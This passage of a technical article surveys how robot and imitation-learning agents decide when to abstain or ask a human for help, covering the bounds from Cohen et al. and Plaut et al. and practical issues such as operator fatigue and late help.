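The method also increased the number of successes, by 23 for SmolVLA and 48 for π₀, out of 720 episodes each. Part of this improvement must be variation between runs. In one group of 30 episodes, π₀'s successes rose from one to seven, but only three of the episodes that went ahead had involved any extra reasoning, and the others used the unchanged policy.

On a real robot arm, 34 of 40 abstentions prevented a failure. Success in scenes with new objects added as distractors rose from 37% to 50%.

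The check delayed the first movement by about half a second, or 1.6 seconds with extra reasoning. This delay is harmless because the arm is at rest, and if the alarm sounds, there is no motion to stop. But the software checks only once, before the policy has acted, so it cannot catch shift caused by the policy's own actions.

### A rule for when to ask

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator whose uncertainty about the demonstrator determines how likely it is to ask for help. The imitator keeps many models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These minimums can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

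| Situation | Model 1 (left, right) | Model 2 (left, right) | Imitator goes left | Imitator goes right | Imitator asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some disagreement | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Traffic cone ahead | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half a metre off centre | 0.97, 0.03 | 0.03, 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

Like the variance between models in an ensemble, the rule responds to epistemic uncertainty and ignores aleatoric uncertainty, so the imitator nearly always requests help when it is off centre and never does at the cone.

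The imitator ranks the models by weight, which combines a model's starting weight with how well it fits the demonstrator's past choices. It treats a model as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Only the demonstrator's actions change the weights, so the imitator does not treat its own actions as evidence about the demonstrator. This avoids one route to the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

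Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true demonstrator model has starting weight w, it stays among the plausible models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also prove that the probability of asking the demonstrator shrinks over time, in the sense that the sum of its cubes over all future steps has a finite expected value. Finally, if an event is sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator acts, it is also unlikely when the imitator acts, apart from the small chance that the true model drops out. The learner needs no resets or separate training phase, so the result applies even when a mistake can't be undone, as in a car crash.

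The bounds are extremely loose, though. If the imitator chooses between two actions, with w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true model stays plausible with probability at least 99%, but the limit on the sum of cubes is about 5 × 10¹⁵. At ten decisions a second, the imitator could ask at every step for millions of years without exceeding that limit. The limit on bad events is uninformative, even for a single step, unless the demonstrator would cause the event less than once in about 10⁷³⁰⁰⁰ tries.

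The rule can perform far better than its bounds guarantee. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients, with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the agent 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. About 12,300 of the steps called for a recommendation, and the imitator asked in roughly 4% of those.

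The theory assumes that the true demonstrator is among the models, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. If all the models share a mistake, the imitator does not ask for help, just as an ensemble would give no warning. Someone also has to choose α well below w without knowing w. The result about bad events also requires the world and the demonstrator to react to an action in the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator took it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) studies a related rule, under which a reward-seeking agent hands control to a mentor when its expected value is low.

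### When one mistake is final

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies irreparable mistakes directly, without needing to track models of the demonstrator. At each step, an agent acts or asks a mentor, and each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe. The probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is the product of these chances.

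They first show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the run gets longer, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own right action, so asking in one section teaches the agent nothing about the others.

Suppose a run lasts a million steps across 10,000 sections, and the agent asks so rarely that it has to guess nearly everywhere and is wrong about half the time. With a suitable choice of constants, each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but after 500,000 of them the agent's chance of having survived is about 4 in a million.

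The positive result needs two assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn, which rules out policies whose answers in different sections are unrelated. The mentor's action in one situation must also be nearly as safe in a similar one, with the added risk at most proportional to the distance between them. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that learns a policy from the mentor's answers and also queries the mentor whenever it has no record of the mentor taking the proposed action in a similar enough situation. As the run gets longer, both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps with a query go to zero.

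This gives some theoretical support to the feature-distance alarms and suggests how often they might prompt questions. If each input consists of n numbers, the bound on the share of steps with a question falls in proportion to T^(−1/(4n + 2)), ignoring slower-changing factors. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps when n is 1 and about 4 trillion times as many when n is 10. The policy features described earlier had 1,024 dimensions. An actual robot may ask much less often than the bound allows, since its inputs fill only a small part of that space, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

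*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to settings where actions change later states, as they do for any robot. The agent's average shortfall and the rate at which it asks for help still both go to zero.

### Tired operators, late answers and idle robots

In the theory, the mentor answers every question correctly before the next step, but real operators have limited patience. At the rates in the first example, a robot running 1,000 two-minute rollouts would raise an alarm about every 23 minutes. An operator supervising 20 such robots would get one about every 69 seconds, and more than half would be false. The operator could easily start approving whatever the robots propose, which would break the assumption of accurate help that KnowNo's guarantee depends on.

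Interrupting the expert less often may help more than reducing the total number of queries. Cohen and colleagues describe a method by Hoque and others (2021) in which queries to the expert begin when the estimated error rises above one threshold and stop only when it falls below a lower one. The expert answers more queries in total but switches attention less often.

Help can also arrive too late. If the alarm sounds when a car travelling at 10 metres per second is half a metre from the verge and pointing one degree towards it, a person has about three seconds to look up, understand the scene and steer. Slowing the car while it waits gives the person more time, so asking for help usually requires a fallback controller as well. Asking is a much better option for a robot arm paused above a table, which can wait for minutes.

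When the alarm sounds, the agent sometimes has nobody to ask for help. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, notes that a capable mentor can be too costly at scale and studies an agent that can decline to act instead. Declining works for a robot that has not yet picked anything up, but for a car already on the road it is another action with its own risks.

The number of prevented failures means little without the number of completed tasks, because a robot that always abstains never fails. In the most severely altered scenes used by Izzo and colleagues, SmolVLA abstained in 236 of 240 episodes. It gave up almost no successes, because without the check it had succeeded in only two episodes. But it still completed only four tasks, and no choice of threshold would have helped much. A robot that keeps meeting such scenes needs a better policy, and an expert who takes over after the alarm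 can supply the missing demonstrations.
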